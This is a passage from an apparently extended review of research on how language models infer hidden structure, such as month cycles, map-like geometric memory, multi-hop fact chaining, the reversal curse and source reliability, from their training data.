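Gurnee and Tegmark describe coherent representations of space and time as basic ingredients of a model of how the world works, but they do not claim to have found a full one. Their results also do not explain how language models acquire these representations. Several groups have tried to explain this in the past two years.

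### Why the months form a circle

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives such maps from counts of word pairs. In its clearest case, the activations for the twelve months in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, lie around a circle in calendar order. The same circle appears in simple word embeddings that the researchers computed from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia.

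Let P_ij be the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and P_i the overall frequency of word i. The researchers compare how often two words meet with how often they would meet by chance:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)] ≈ log [P_ij / (P_i P_j)].

M_ij is zero when words i and j appear together as often as chance predicts, and about 0.67 when they appear together twice that often. Embeddings with d dimensions keep the d strongest patterns in the table of these values, much as latent semantic analysis keeps the dimensions with the largest weights.

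How often two months occur together in Wikipedia depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. January and March, for example, occur together about as often, relative to chance, as June and August do. Moving every month forward by one therefore leaves the table of co-occurrences almost unchanged. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, and it determines the shape of the strongest patterns in the table.

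To see why, imagine giving each month a value that rises and falls smoothly once a year. If we replace each month's value with a weighted average of all the months, using the same weights for the same gaps, we get the same wave back at a different height. Waves are therefore the basic patterns of any table with this symmetry. The slowest wave is the strongest, and it comes in two versions a quarter of a year apart. The two main coordinates of month m are then proportional to

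cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12),

which trace out a circle. Faster waves add smaller ripples in further dimensions.

Historical years do not form a cycle, so the same reasoning predicts an open curve with ripples, which the researchers found in both the Wikipedia embeddings and Gemma. For the 48 contiguous American states, they built an artificial table in which the value for two states depended only on the distance between them. The table's strongest patterns vary slowly across the map and resemble those in the Wikipedia embeddings and Gemma. The theory predicts the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves well, but it usually gets their absolute size wrong.

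Karkada and colleagues cite two related findings. In 2026, Prieto and colleagues observed the cyclic pattern of months in Wikipedia and found that another kind of neural network turned it into a circle. A 2025 study found similar geometry in transformers trained on graphs.

### A circle without the evidence for it

The researchers then removed the direct evidence of which months go together by setting every value for a pair of months in the Wikipedia table to what chance would give. They computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for 25,000 words from the altered table. They left out "May" because it is also a verb. The other months again formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between them came close to the deleted values.

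The information about the order of the months came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" occurs more often near "August". In a smaller test, the names of the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order. Words unrelated to the seasons, such as the names of numbers, did not work.

Karkada and colleagues explain this with a latent variable, the time of year. Suppose that the year has only two halves. "December" and "ski" are both 50% more common than average in the winter half and 50% less common in the summer half, while "beach" follows the opposite pattern. If the words are otherwise independent, "December" and "ski" will occur together

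(1.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 2 = 1.25

times as often as chance predicts, and "December" and "beach" only 0.75 times as often. With a continuous year, the general form is

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)],

where tᵢ is the time of year at which word i is most common, and K depends only on the gap between the two words' seasons. The symmetry no longer has to be assumed, because it follows from the fact that the season affects all these words.

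The seasonal pattern grows stronger in proportion to the number of words that depend on the season. The deleted part of the table has only 12 × 12 = 144 entries out of 625 million, so removing it hardly affects a pattern that many other words share. Karkada and colleagues mention a similar result from 2020, in which embeddings could still complete analogies such as "king is to man as queen is to woman" after researchers removed every sentence that contained both words of a pair.

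I think this experiment comes closer than the other studies to what the hotel example requires. The method had no information that seasons exist, and it recovered the order of the months from a table with no direct evidence of that order.

### From a readable map to an inferred one

A successful probe does not prove that the language model has inferred a hidden variable and uses it. That conclusion could be wrong in three ways.

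**The answer may be in the training data.** The web has many tables of latitudes, distance charts and dates of death, so Gurnee and Tegmark's probes could have picked up facts that the models memorised. The word-count studies avoid much of this problem. Karkada and colleagues deleted all numbers with a decimal point from Wikipedia before counting, which removes coordinates in decimal form. A count of neighbouring words also can't use a coordinate the way a reader can.

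Deleting the month pairs is a stronger control because it also removes the information in lists that name the months in order. But the researchers edited a table of counts rather than deleting the sentences from a language model's corpus and retraining the model. The experiment therefore shows that a model could learn the calendar from seasonal words like "skiing" and "beach", but Gemma may still have learned much of it from lists.

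**The probe may supply the structure.** A probe learns from labelled examples, and with enough dimensions it can fit almost anything. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so a linear probe trained on 48 states could reproduce their coordinates exactly, even if the coordinates had been shuffled first. Louwerse and Zwaan had a similar problem when they searched the 300 dimensions of each newspaper's embeddings for the ones that best matched latitude and longitude. The best correlations were between 0.27 and 0.49. With 50 cities, the best of 300 columns of random numbers would typically reach about 0.4, so these results mean very little. The best dimensions also differed between newspapers. Louwerse and Zwaan themselves considered the approach undesirable.

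The usual remedy is to test the probe on names it was not trained on. Karkada and colleagues trained probes on the embeddings of 60 years between 1900 and 2020 and tested them on 60 others. When a probe could use as many dimensions as it had training examples, its error fell to zero on those examples but rose sharply on the other years. With fewer dimensions, it could predict years it had not seen, so the embeddings must contain some information about time.

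Location probes need a stricter test that leaves out a whole state or country. A probe that has learned where Dallas and Houston are can place Austin fairly well if the model merely represents all three as Texan. Such a test would show whether the probe has found a direction that corresponds to "further north" everywhere or only a set of regional clusters.

Another control uses no labels, so a probe cannot have created the structure. The circle of months appears when researchers plot the directions in which the activations vary most, and the newspaper maps came from similarities alone. But the directions of greatest variation also capture features unrelated to meaning. For the American states, the strongest direction in Gemma separated two-token names, such as "New York" and "West Virginia", from the rest, and Karkada and colleagues left it out of their comparison with the map.

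**The model may not use what the probe finds.** An activation can correlate with latitude without affecting anything the model writes. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activation and check whether the model's output changes as it should. Gurnee and Tegmark used their probes to find individual neurons that respond to place or time, then applied what they call basic causal interventions. They consider the results strong evidence that the models use these features.

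Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, also combined probes with interventions to test whether models use their representations of where objects are. They conclude that language models encode linear models of space. However, the object positions came from a synthetic dataset, so the study provides more evidence about how models handle spatial information than about what they inferred from their training corpus.

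The evidence is less clear on whether models use a circle of months to calculate. A circle would be a convenient way to work out what comes five months after November, and Karkada and colleagues cite several studies in which models calculate with curved representations of this kind. But another work they cite, by Feucht and colleagues (2026), reports in its title that Llama "uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts". If so, a model may represent the months as a circle and still do the sum another way.

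### Inference or aggregation

Researchers describe these results in two ways. Landauer and Dumais speak of induction and inference, because the method finds similarities that no passage contains. Tehenan and colleagues speak of world models. By contrast, Gatti (2022), in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, argues that a map does not strictly require spatial computation, since it can come from the statistics of language. Karkada and colleagues trace the geometry to counts of word pairs, and those counts to a latent variable.

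I doubt that "aggregation" and "inference" are always conflicting descriptions. If the season determines which words occur together, then finding the strongest pattern in the counts is a way of finding the season, so aggregation can be how the inference works. The disagreement matters more when we ask what else a model could infer, because methods that rely only on pairwise counts have definite limits.

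If only direct co-occurrence matters, the map should disappear when the places or months never appear together. The months still formed a circle without it, but in *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, Jones controlled the co-occurrence of city names in an experiment and found that traditional models needed it to reproduce a map. A model that stores individual instances of text reproduced the map without it. The corpora may explain the difference between months and cities. Wikipedia contains many other words that vary with the season, whereas text made up mainly of statements about the relative positions of cities offers few indirect clues. The failure with the names of numbers fits this explanation.

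Pairwise counts that ignore word order also treat "Memphis is north of Nashville" and "Nashville is north of Memphis" alike, although only one can be true. This is why the newspaper maps could not distinguish north from south. Louwerse and Zwaan acknowledge that their method would have produced the same map if the real geography were reversed. A probe on a language model gets the directions right, but only because its training labels include them. A better test is to ask the model which of two cities is further north, using pairs whose relative position no document is likely to state.

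*Connecting the Dots* provides a test of this kind from fine-tuning, using cities identified only by codes. The training data gave distances or directions between a coded city and known cities, but left out known cities close to the coded one. Anyone who looked only at which names appeared together would therefore place City 50337, the code for Paris, far from Paris. GPT-3.5 still often named the right city, so a language model can infer a location from more than pairs of names, at least in fine-tuning.

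A map's errors can also help show whether it comes from word statistics, because such a map should be distorted wherever the way people write about things does not match their true arrangement. Karkada and colleagues found this in the Wikipedia embeddings, where the curve of historical years has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss those years together. A representation of time itself would keep the years evenly spaced. Researchers could look for the same kinks in larger models, and for pairs of distant cities that a model places too close together because business or sport links them.

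Gemma corrects at least one error that a fixed table of counts cannot. In the Wikipedia embeddings, "May" has a single position that mixes the month with the verb. When a prompt makes clear that the word means the month, Gemma's activations for it move towards the right place on the circle over successive layers. This correction happens while Gemma processes the prompt, so it does not show that Gemma inferred anything beyond the counts during training.

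The timing of learning might also separate the two accounts. Karkada and colleagues cite several studies in which language models learn simple correlations between pairs of tokens before more complex ones. A map that depends on counts should therefore appear early in pretraining. If the model has to combine the content of sentences, for instance to work out a location from distances, the map should appear later and improve after the simple correlations have stopped changing.

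The most important prediction for the broken lift is that a hidden variable leaves a stronger pattern when it affects more words. The season influences the use of many words throughout Wikipedia, so its pattern is among the strongest in the table. One hotel's lift affects a few words in thirty reviews, so a method that keeps only the strongest patterns would discard it, just as the small example discarded the difference between reviews 1 and 2. A large language model can also store facts tied to a particular name and date, so it does not face exactly the same limit. But to learn about the lift, it would have to connect complaints about the stairs at one hotel in one summer, and word-pair counts over the whole corpus are too coarse to make that connection.

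## When separately learned facts combine inside a model

To learn that the lift was broken, a model would have to combine complaints from reviews that appear at very different points in its training. Each batch of text changes the weights a little, and most of the thirty reviews will fall in separate batches, so any connection between them must come from how these small changes add up. Experiments on invented worlds, where researchers control every training example, show that models can combine separate facts this way, but also that some models can recite two facts perfectly and still cannot combine them.

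### A lookup table and a map

In a hypothetical example, eight towns lie on a ring road, and each training document names two neighbouring towns. The towns form a cycle graph, with the towns as nodes and the roads between neighbours as edges. Given one town, the model has to predict a neighbour.

It could do so with a lookup table. Each town gets an arbitrary embedding Φ, and a separate matrix W records which pairs occurred together. The score for town v after town u is

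f(u)[v] = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v).

If the embeddings are all at right angles to each other, this is 1 for neighbours and 0 for every other pair. This arrangement, which Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues call associative memory in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2026), contains only what the documents state.

The alternative is to put the information into the embeddings themselves. Give town number m the coordinates cos(2πm/8) and sin(2πm/8), which place the towns around a circle, like the months in Gemma. The score is then simply the product of two embeddings,

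f(u)[v] = Φ(u) · Φ(v) = cos(2πk/8),

where k is the number of stretches between the two towns.

| Stretches between the towns | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the lookup table | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score from the map | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 |

Both methods rank the neighbours above the other towns. (On the map a town scores highest with itself, so the network needs an extra step to suppress that.) But the map also distinguishes a pair of towns two stretches apart from a pair on opposite sides of the ring, although no document mentions either pair. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this map-like storage geometric memory.

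A model can learn about longer distances by keeping some patterns in the data and dropping others. As with the months, waves around the ring make up the table of neighbours. Suppose a traveller can stay put or move one town in either direction. Apart from a constant that treats all towns alike, the slowest wave has a weight of 2.41 and the next slowest a weight of 1. For four moves, we raise these weights to the fourth power, which gives 34 and 1. The slowest wave therefore explains most of the variation in which towns lie within a few moves of each other, so a model that keeps mainly this wave has learned about long journeys from documents about single stretches.

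The simplest network that Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained had only an embedding layer. On the cycle graph, it learned a two-dimensional map like this one, even though it had 100 dimensions available. Transformers learned similar but less tidy maps on small graphs. The researchers suspect that a transformer mixes the two kinds of memory.

### Paths that no example shows

Their main experiment used a type of graph that Bachmann and Nagarajan had designed to make language models fail in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024). In this path-star graph, many separate arms of equal length extend from a central node. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on single edges, in both directions, and on finding the path from the centre to a given node at the end of an arm. The first step of the path is the hard one because the model has to work back from the end to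 choose the right arm, which would take up to ten successive lookups with a lookup table. Each later step only continues along the arm.

The researchers taught the second task on 75% of the arms and tested it on the rest. The model had trained on every edge of the test arms, but never on a whole path along one. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, with arms six to ten steps long, it chose the correct first step far more often than chance, and on some graphs every time. With 5,000 arms, a random guess would be right one time in 5,000. The model succeeded even when the loss covered only the first step, so training gave it no help with the steps in between. Models of this kind fail on even tiny graphs of this type when the graph is in the prompt instead of the weights.

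The model could pick the correct first node in a single comparison because the embedding of an arm's last node was more similar to that of the first node on the same arm than to those of first nodes on other arms. When the researchers froze the embeddings so that no map could form, the model failed.

Nobody knows why the map forms. It doesn't require training on the path task, since the same clusters appeared in models trained only on edges. After some fine-tuning on the first step, these models also did well on unseen arms. On small graphs, the networks had enough room for a lookup table instead, because versions with frozen embeddings used one to fit the same edges. The table is also easier to learn. On a tiny graph, it formed in two training steps, while the map took about 100. The map doesn't save much space either. Noroozizadeh and colleagues calculate that for sparse graphs like these,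 a lookup table takes at most twice as much space as a map, and sometimes no more.

This last result complicates the argument from compression, according to which a model will infer a hidden fact when doing so saves space. Here a larger structure forms even though it saves little or no space, so a model may relate separate facts more readily than we would expect from the training loss or the lack of space.

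However, a map of this kind records only how close two things are, and every edge in the graph represents the same relation. Web text relates an architect to one village by birth, to another by a commission and to a third by a lawsuit, and a model cannot distinguish these relations by closeness alone. Noroozizadeh and colleagues note that geometric memory is approximate and may produce false associations. Their evidence of reasoning also comes only from symbolic tasks, in which a model trains repeatedly on the same edges and on nothing else.

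### Chains of two facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, used facts with different relations. They invented a world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations and gave each entity 20 random facts, for a total of 40,000 stated facts. They also trained the model on inferred facts, each of which chains two stated ones. For example, "Barack's wife was born in 1964" follows from "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". The model had to give the last item (here, 1964) without writing down the middle one (Michelle). The training data included 5% of the stated facts only on their own, never as part of a chain.

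In one run, the training data had 7.2 inferred facts for every stated one. A small transformer memorised all of it in about 14,000 steps, and until then it had never got more than 9.2% of new chains right. With further training, accuracy on new chains rose to almost 100% after about 50 times as many steps, a delayed improvement called grokking. At a batch size of 512, this improvement took more than a thousand passes over the data.

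The ratio of inferred to stated facts determined how long the model took to generalise to new chains. With 18 inferred facts for every stated one, it reached 96.7% accuracy on new chains before it had finished memorising the training data. Adding more entities at the same ratio did not change this pattern.

Wang and colleagues explain this by comparing how much two solutions have to store. At a ratio of 7.2, memorising everything takes 8.2 entries per stated fact. Chaining takes at most two, because the model needs one copy of a fact in its lower layers to look up the first link and another in its upper layers to look up the second. Training tends towards the solution that stores less, partly because of weight decay, a common setting that steadily shrinks the weights. By this count, chaining saves no storage at a ratio of one or below.

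The two copies also explain why the model never chained two of the facts from the 5%, even after two million steps. A fact that never serves as a second link in training has no copy in the upper layers, so the model can't find it there when answering a question that depends on it. Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by making layers share weights.

In these experiments, the model combines the facts when it answers, within a single forward pass. It learned to chain them during training, but it did not store the conclusion in advance.

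### Inferring a value from comparisons

Another task in the same paper more closely resembles the broken lift example. Wang and colleagues gave 1,000 entities 20 attributes, such as age, and trained a model on values and comparisons. For each attribute, they withheld the values of some entities and gave only comparisons between these and other entities. For example, the model might learn that one person is older than a second and younger than a third, but never see the first person's age. They then tested the model on comparisons between two people whose ages were withheld, using only questions that required working through at least two other people.

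After long training, the model answered 99.3% of the questions correctly. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading models of the time, scored between 11% and 37% with the facts in their prompts. Guessing would score 33%. Wang and colleagues examined the trained model and found that it had inferred most of the missing values.

This is good evidence for inference during training, since the weights contained values that did not appear in any training example. Compression can explain this inference, because one value for a person's age replaces many comparisons. On average, more than 50 facts linked each person in the test questions to others. But those comparisons all had the same form, and the training set contained little else.

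Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, also got a model to recover unstated facts. They removed some facts from the training data but kept chains that ran through them. This is like training a model on several documents that give the county and mayor of an architect's birthplace, but none that name the birthplace, and finding that the model can name it. In their format, the questions about the birthplace and its mayor begin with the same tokens, so the model has the same internal state at that point in both. Learning to answer the question about the mayor therefore also shaped its answer to the one about the birthplace.

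### First links and second links

Ye and colleagues mainly studied which training examples chaining depends on. Their model first memorised the training data, then chained new combinations of facts that had already appeared in chains, and finally learned to use a fact that had never been in a chain, but only as the first link. It reached the final stage when 80% of the stated facts also appeared in chains, but never when the share was 50% or 30%. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that the second link is a persistent bottleneck.

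To test this, the researchers removed certain facts from the second position in every training chain. The model failed on exactly the chains that needed those facts in that position, even though it knew them and could use them as first links. The more often a fact appeared as a second link, the sooner the model learned new chains that ended with it.

Their results also give reason for caution about probes. While the model was still only memorising, the researchers could read the middle item of a chain from the model's activations 92% of the time for facts used in training chains, but the model could not answer new chained questions. Later, different questions with the same middle item came to produce similar activations, but this was not always enough. In larger models and with longer chains, the activations became similar well before the model could answer.

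Longer chains of facts are much harder to learn. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models on chains of two, three and four links. The amount of training data needed grew exponentially with the number of links, and teaching in a helpful order reduced the problem but did not remove it. The path-star model could follow paths of up to ten steps because its map turned the whole path into one comparison. This probably requires every edge to mean the same thing.

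Large pretrained models have an advantage over these small ones because web text has already trained them on many chains. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The two-hop curse*, found that fine-tuned models could not chain two invented facts without writing out the steps, but could chain an invented fact with a real one. For example, a model that learns that an invented person lives in Tokyo may be able to name the language spoken in that person's city.

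Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, looked for the parts of a model that make this possible. They fine-tuned OLMo-7b, an open model with seven billion weights, on facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo". They describe three groups of components. Informative components store the new fact, upstream components use the question to find it, and downstream components turn what they find into the answer, here from Tokyo to Japanese. To identify an informative component C, they replaced only its weights W_C with the fine-tuned ones, W′_C, and measured the change

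I_C = R[W_C ← W′_C] − R,

where R measures how well the model does on the question, for instance the log probability of the right answer. For John Doe's city, the informative components were in the early and middle layers, and the components that looked up the language came later. Fine-tuning stored the fact, but the other two groups came from pretraining.

On their account, a model learns these other components when it trains on a consequence of something it already knows. If the model has already learned that Mary lives in Rome, training on a sentence about the language of Mary's city rewards it for using that fact. If the consequence comes first, the model can only memorise it. Feng and colleagues tested this by training OLMo further on new facts and their consequences. As they predicted, the model failed to generalise when all the facts came after their consequences. In a shuffled corpus,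 a well-known fact will come before many of its consequences. An obscure fact with a single consequence has only an even chance of coming first, but the model can still apply components it learned from better-known facts.

OLMo also succeeded where the small models had failed. After learning that the mayor of Tokyo was John Doe, it could identify the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple, using the new fact as the second link. Feng and colleagues found that fine-tuning stores a fact in both early and late layers, and that the late copy makes this possible. The bottleneck in small models may therefore be less severe in large ones. But OLMo generalised only at certain learning rates (the size of each weight update), and the researchers measured how highly it ranked the right answer among a set of options, which is easier than producing it.

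### Moving a code name towards Paris

Models may identify the unnamed cities of Treutlein and colleagues by a simpler process. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the city task and several others with Google's Gemma 3 12B. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. When they limited the addition to a single layer, it shifted the model's activations in almost the same direction whatever the text was about. They then replaced LoRA with a steering vector, a single trained list of numbers that they added to the activations wherever the city's code name appeared. This worked at least as well as LoRA.

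A simplified calculation shows how a single vector could combine thousands of distances. Let v be the vector, starting from zero, and let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on training item i, which is the direction in which the loss on that item rises fastest. If each step has size η, then after n items

v = −η (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ).

Each distance pushes the vector v towards all the places that far from a known city. Only Paris fits every distance, so the part of the sum that points towards Paris keeps growing. The vector doesn't have to preserve any of the separate distances.

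Wang, Engels and colleagues suggest that this works because the model already represents the concept and has circuits that use it. This is close to the Alignment Forum objection that fine-tuning merely connects a new label to an old idea. But this does not fully explain the results. Fine-tuning with LoRA in every layer produced almost no out-of-context reasoning on the city and function tasks. On the function task, training runs with different random seeds produced vectors that pointed in quite different directions. None was close to the obvious candidate, the difference between the model's activations for the code name and for the real function.

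In the hotel example, the hotel's name could serve the same purpose as the code name, since every review is about the hotel. The model could then learn one direction that represents a hotel with poor access. But a lift being out of order for one summer is a more specific fact, so the model would also have to tie it to a date.

### Facts that a model can recite but not use

Berglund, Tong and colleagues found in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the researchers fine-tuned models on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When a prompt gave only the description, the right name was no more likely than random words. A lookup table would behave the same way if it had an entry from the name to the film but none from the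 film to the name. The path-star experiments had the same problem, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that on large graphs they had to include every edge in both directions.

The curse depends partly on how developers train a model. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, and 0% for Llama. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, say that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens because of Zipf's law, the tendency for a few words and names to make up most of what people write while the rest are rare. A corpus will usually describe a famous director in both orders, but it may mention an obscure one only once. To remedy this, they train on each text a second time in reverse, keeping names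 and similar phrases intact.

Treutlein and colleagues report an apparent exception. They fine-tuned models on the outputs of functions with meaningless names, and the models could then also work backwards from an output to an input. This probably doesn't require reading any stored pair in reverse, because a model that has connected the name with "add five" can subtract five, which it learned to do in pretraining. When researchers pair a celebrity with a film at random, a model can't work out the name in this way, because nothing about the film suggests it.

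Models can also fail to use facts they have stored when no reversal is involved. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people and then fine-tuned them to answer questions about half of those people. The models had memorised the biographies with over 99% accuracy, yet they scored close to zero on questions about the other half. Even a model with about 7,000 weights per person that had trained on each person 1,350 times did this poorly. Varying the biographies, for instance by rewording them, let the models use the facts to answer questions. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) finds something similar in a theoretical analysis of small models. In these models, repetition in pretraining makes facts easier to retrieve after fine-tuning, but a larger number of possible phrasings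 makes them harder to retrieve unless the fine-tuning covers enough of those phrasings.

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether models could use facts they had stored perfectly, for example to say whether a number was odd or even, or which of two people had the higher value. The models struggled unless they wrote out their steps in both training and testing. When asked which person had a given attribute, they scored virtually 0%. Wang, Yue and colleagues obtained near-perfect comparisons, but their training data contained many comparisons for every stated value, and they trained far past the point of memorisation.

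Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested which facts real pretrained models can build on. They took 70 relations that the models had already learned, such as the continent of a place, and assigned a random animal to each answer, such as a crab to Europe. They then fine-tuned the models on statements such as that the emblem of Italy in a certain novel shows a crab, without ever mentioning that the animal depends on the continent. A model that had inferred this would also give Munich a crab.

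The best predictor of success was how accurately a linear probe could read the original answers from the model's activations before fine-tuning. Across the 70 relations, the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of eleven models. The model's ability to state the original facts was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74, which fell to between 0.40 and 0.58 after the researchers controlled for the probe's accuracy. The models' mistakes also matched the probe's best guesses more often than they matched the original model's most likely answers.

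This fits the idea that facts are more useful to a model when stored as a map, with European places near one another, than as a separate entry for each place. The evidence is only correlational, since Mehri and Schütze did not change how a model stored a relation and then measure the effect.

### Common and obscure entities in a web corpus

For a subject like Paris, web text has nearly everything that helped in these experiments. Thousands of documents state the basic facts in different words and in both orders. Many others, such as train timetables and wine reviews, depend on those facts without stating them, so the ratio of consequences to stated facts is very high. Paris also appears as both a first and a second link, since "the capital of France" leads to Paris, and a sentence about a painter's home town may require the model to know something about Paris.

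The town hall's architect is at the other extreme. One page names the architect and another gives the birthplace, each in one wording and one order. No other text depends on either fact, so the model gains nothing in training by combining them. It may still be able to chain one of them with a well-known fact when answering a question. If it has learned the architect's birthplace, it could plausibly say what language people speak there, because many other examples have taught it to go from a place to a language. Asking who designed the town hall in the village next to a famous castle should be harder, because the obscure fact is then the second link. Tests on natural text are needed to show how often current models manage such chains with real facts.

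Frequency may not be the whole explanation, because the correlation Mehri and Schütze found hardly changed when they controlled for how often a relation's subjects occur in pretraining text. So some relations between uncommon things may be easy to draw inferences from because the model has organised that whole area well. However, they used the average frequency for each relation, so their result does not show whether a model can locate a village as reliably as a capital.

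The hotel falls between these extremes. Its thirty reviews come from different guests who describe the problem in their own words, and all concern the same named hotel. Thirty clues is not far short of the fifty or so facts per person that let a small model infer missing ages. But that model trained on little besides those facts, and for far longer than it needed to memorise them. A pretrained model might process each review once or a few times, among trillions of other tokens that compete for the same weights. Its one advantage over the small model would be that it had already learned what a lift is and why guests complain about stairs.

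## Inferring who wrote a text and how far to trust it

The broken lift changes only a few words in thirty reviews, while the kind of person who wrote a review can affect almost all of its text, including the spelling, the length, the complaints and whether the claims are true. Every document in a pretraining corpus comes from some kind of source, so a model that recognises kinds of source can improve its predictions nearly everywhere. Inferring a hidden variable helps prediction more when the variable affects more tokens, so a model should learn about sources long before it learns about one hotel's lift.

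A model has to make part of this inference afresh for each document, as with the latent concepts of Xie and colleagues, because it can judge an unfamiliar reviewer only from the review itself. But its weights can store what kinds of writers exist, how each kind tends to write, and which websites are usually right. The model could learn these things without any document stating them, by comparing a source's claims with the rest of the corpus.

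### Learning which definitions to trust

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can learn that one source is more reliable than another, and whether this changes what it later learns from them. They used Pythia-2.8B, an open pretrained model with 2.8 billion weights, and facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced each person's name with a meaningless alias and turned the facts into questions and answers, such as "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen". Separate documents, called definitions, linked an alias to a name, as in "Define xyz Cleopatra", but with one of two random strings in place of "Define". The two strings stood for two sources.

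In the first stage, the researchers fine-tuned the model on definitions together with questions and their answers. Definitions with the first tag were always right, so if one linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, the answers about "xyz" were true of Cleopatra. Definitions with the second tag were always wrong, so one might link "abc" to Socrates while the answers about "abc" described somebody else. The researchers did not state in any document which tag was reliable, so the model could learn this only by comparing definitions with answers in other documents.

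The second stage contained only definitions, for new aliases and new people. All were correct, whichever tag they had, and no questions about the new aliases appeared in training, so trusting one tag more than the other could not reduce the loss at this stage. Yet when the researchers asked about the new aliases, the model answered more accurately if the definition had the reliable tag. The training loss was almost the same for both kinds of definition, so the model had memorised both about equally well but made more use of those with the reliable tag.

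The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. It disappeared when each tag was right only half the time in the first stage. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time, the model relied on the tag more than on the evidence, and it absorbed wrong definitions that had the reliable tag better than right definitions that had the unreliable tag.

In the second stage, some definitions had a third tag that was new to the model. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on these than on definitions with the reliable tag, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues do not know why. Perhaps the model had mainly learned to discount the unreliable source, although it did better with the reliable tag when they combined both stages into one.

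The model is unlikely to decide whether to believe a definition by recalling its tag when it answers a question. To test for this, the researchers trained a probe to read the tag from the model's activations while it processed a question about the alias. The probe failed with the usual word order, though it succeeded when the alias came before the tag. The researchers also found that, after the first stage, the gradient for a definition with the reliable tag was more closely aligned with the gradients for the matching questions. Training on such a definition would then also improve the model's answers, so the effect would arise during training, although the researchers say they have no conclusive explanation.

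They then repeated the experiment without a pretrained model. They trained a small transformer, with 19 million weights excluding embeddings, from scratch on data in which aliases stood for numbers from 0 to 99. For example, a definition might link "xyz" to 42, and the model had to answer whether the number behind "xyz" was in a list of eight. Over 50 runs, the model again learned more from definitions with the reliable tag. The effect was weak but statistically very clear, so it does not depend on prior knowledge of Cleopatra or of human sources. However, the model trained on its first-stage data 100 times. When the researchers supplied more questions per alias, it could reach 99% accuracy on new questions, and the definitions no longer made any difference. If pretraining works similarly, a source's reliability should matter most for subjects that few other documents cover.

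On the web, a site's name or house style could serve the same purpose as the tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite a related result by Allen-Zhu and Li, who put a fixed string in front of useful documents and found that models then answered questions about those documents better. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested their own effect only on toy datasets, and they leave testing it on real language models' training data to future work.

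### Truthful sources as a group

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model can learn something general about truth, beyond the reliability of a single website, by grouping sources. A health agency and a newspaper may write about different subjects, but if both are usually right and share features such as a formal style, a model can represent them as one truthful persona. It can then treat a source of that kind as likely to be right even on a subject that the source does not cover in the training data.

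Their first evidence comes from Alpaca, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions. A linear probe could predict from the question alone whether the model's answer would be truthful. Its best F1 score, which combines two kinds of error, was about 65%, better than chance but far from reliable.

Joshi and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on others that shared no facts with them. An automatic judge rated 39% of the original model's answers as truthful, and 74% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers reduced the figure to 10%. Fine-tuning on two ordinary question sets of the same size brought no improvement, so practice at answering questions does not explain the rise. But a model can exploit regularities in TruthfulQA, where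 "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, human judges rated 54% of the original model's answers as truthful and 59% after truthful fine-tuning, a difference well within the margin of error. Untruthful fine-tuning produced a clear drop, to 31%.

These tests show that something in Alpaca affects truthfulness across topics, but not where it came from. To investigate this, the researchers trained small transformers from scratch on equations by invented sources. Each equation began with the name of its source, and each operator had two meanings, one of which the researchers randomly chose as true. For example, an operator might mean addition to truthful sources and subtraction to untruthful ones, so applying it to 3 and 2 would give 5 for a truthful source and 1 for an untruthful one.

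In one version of the data, sources A and B were usually right about all four operators, and C was usually wrong. In the other, each of the three was right about only two operators, with little overlap between them. Both versions also contained four new sources, whose equations never used the fourth operator. One of these, G, was usually right about the other three operators.

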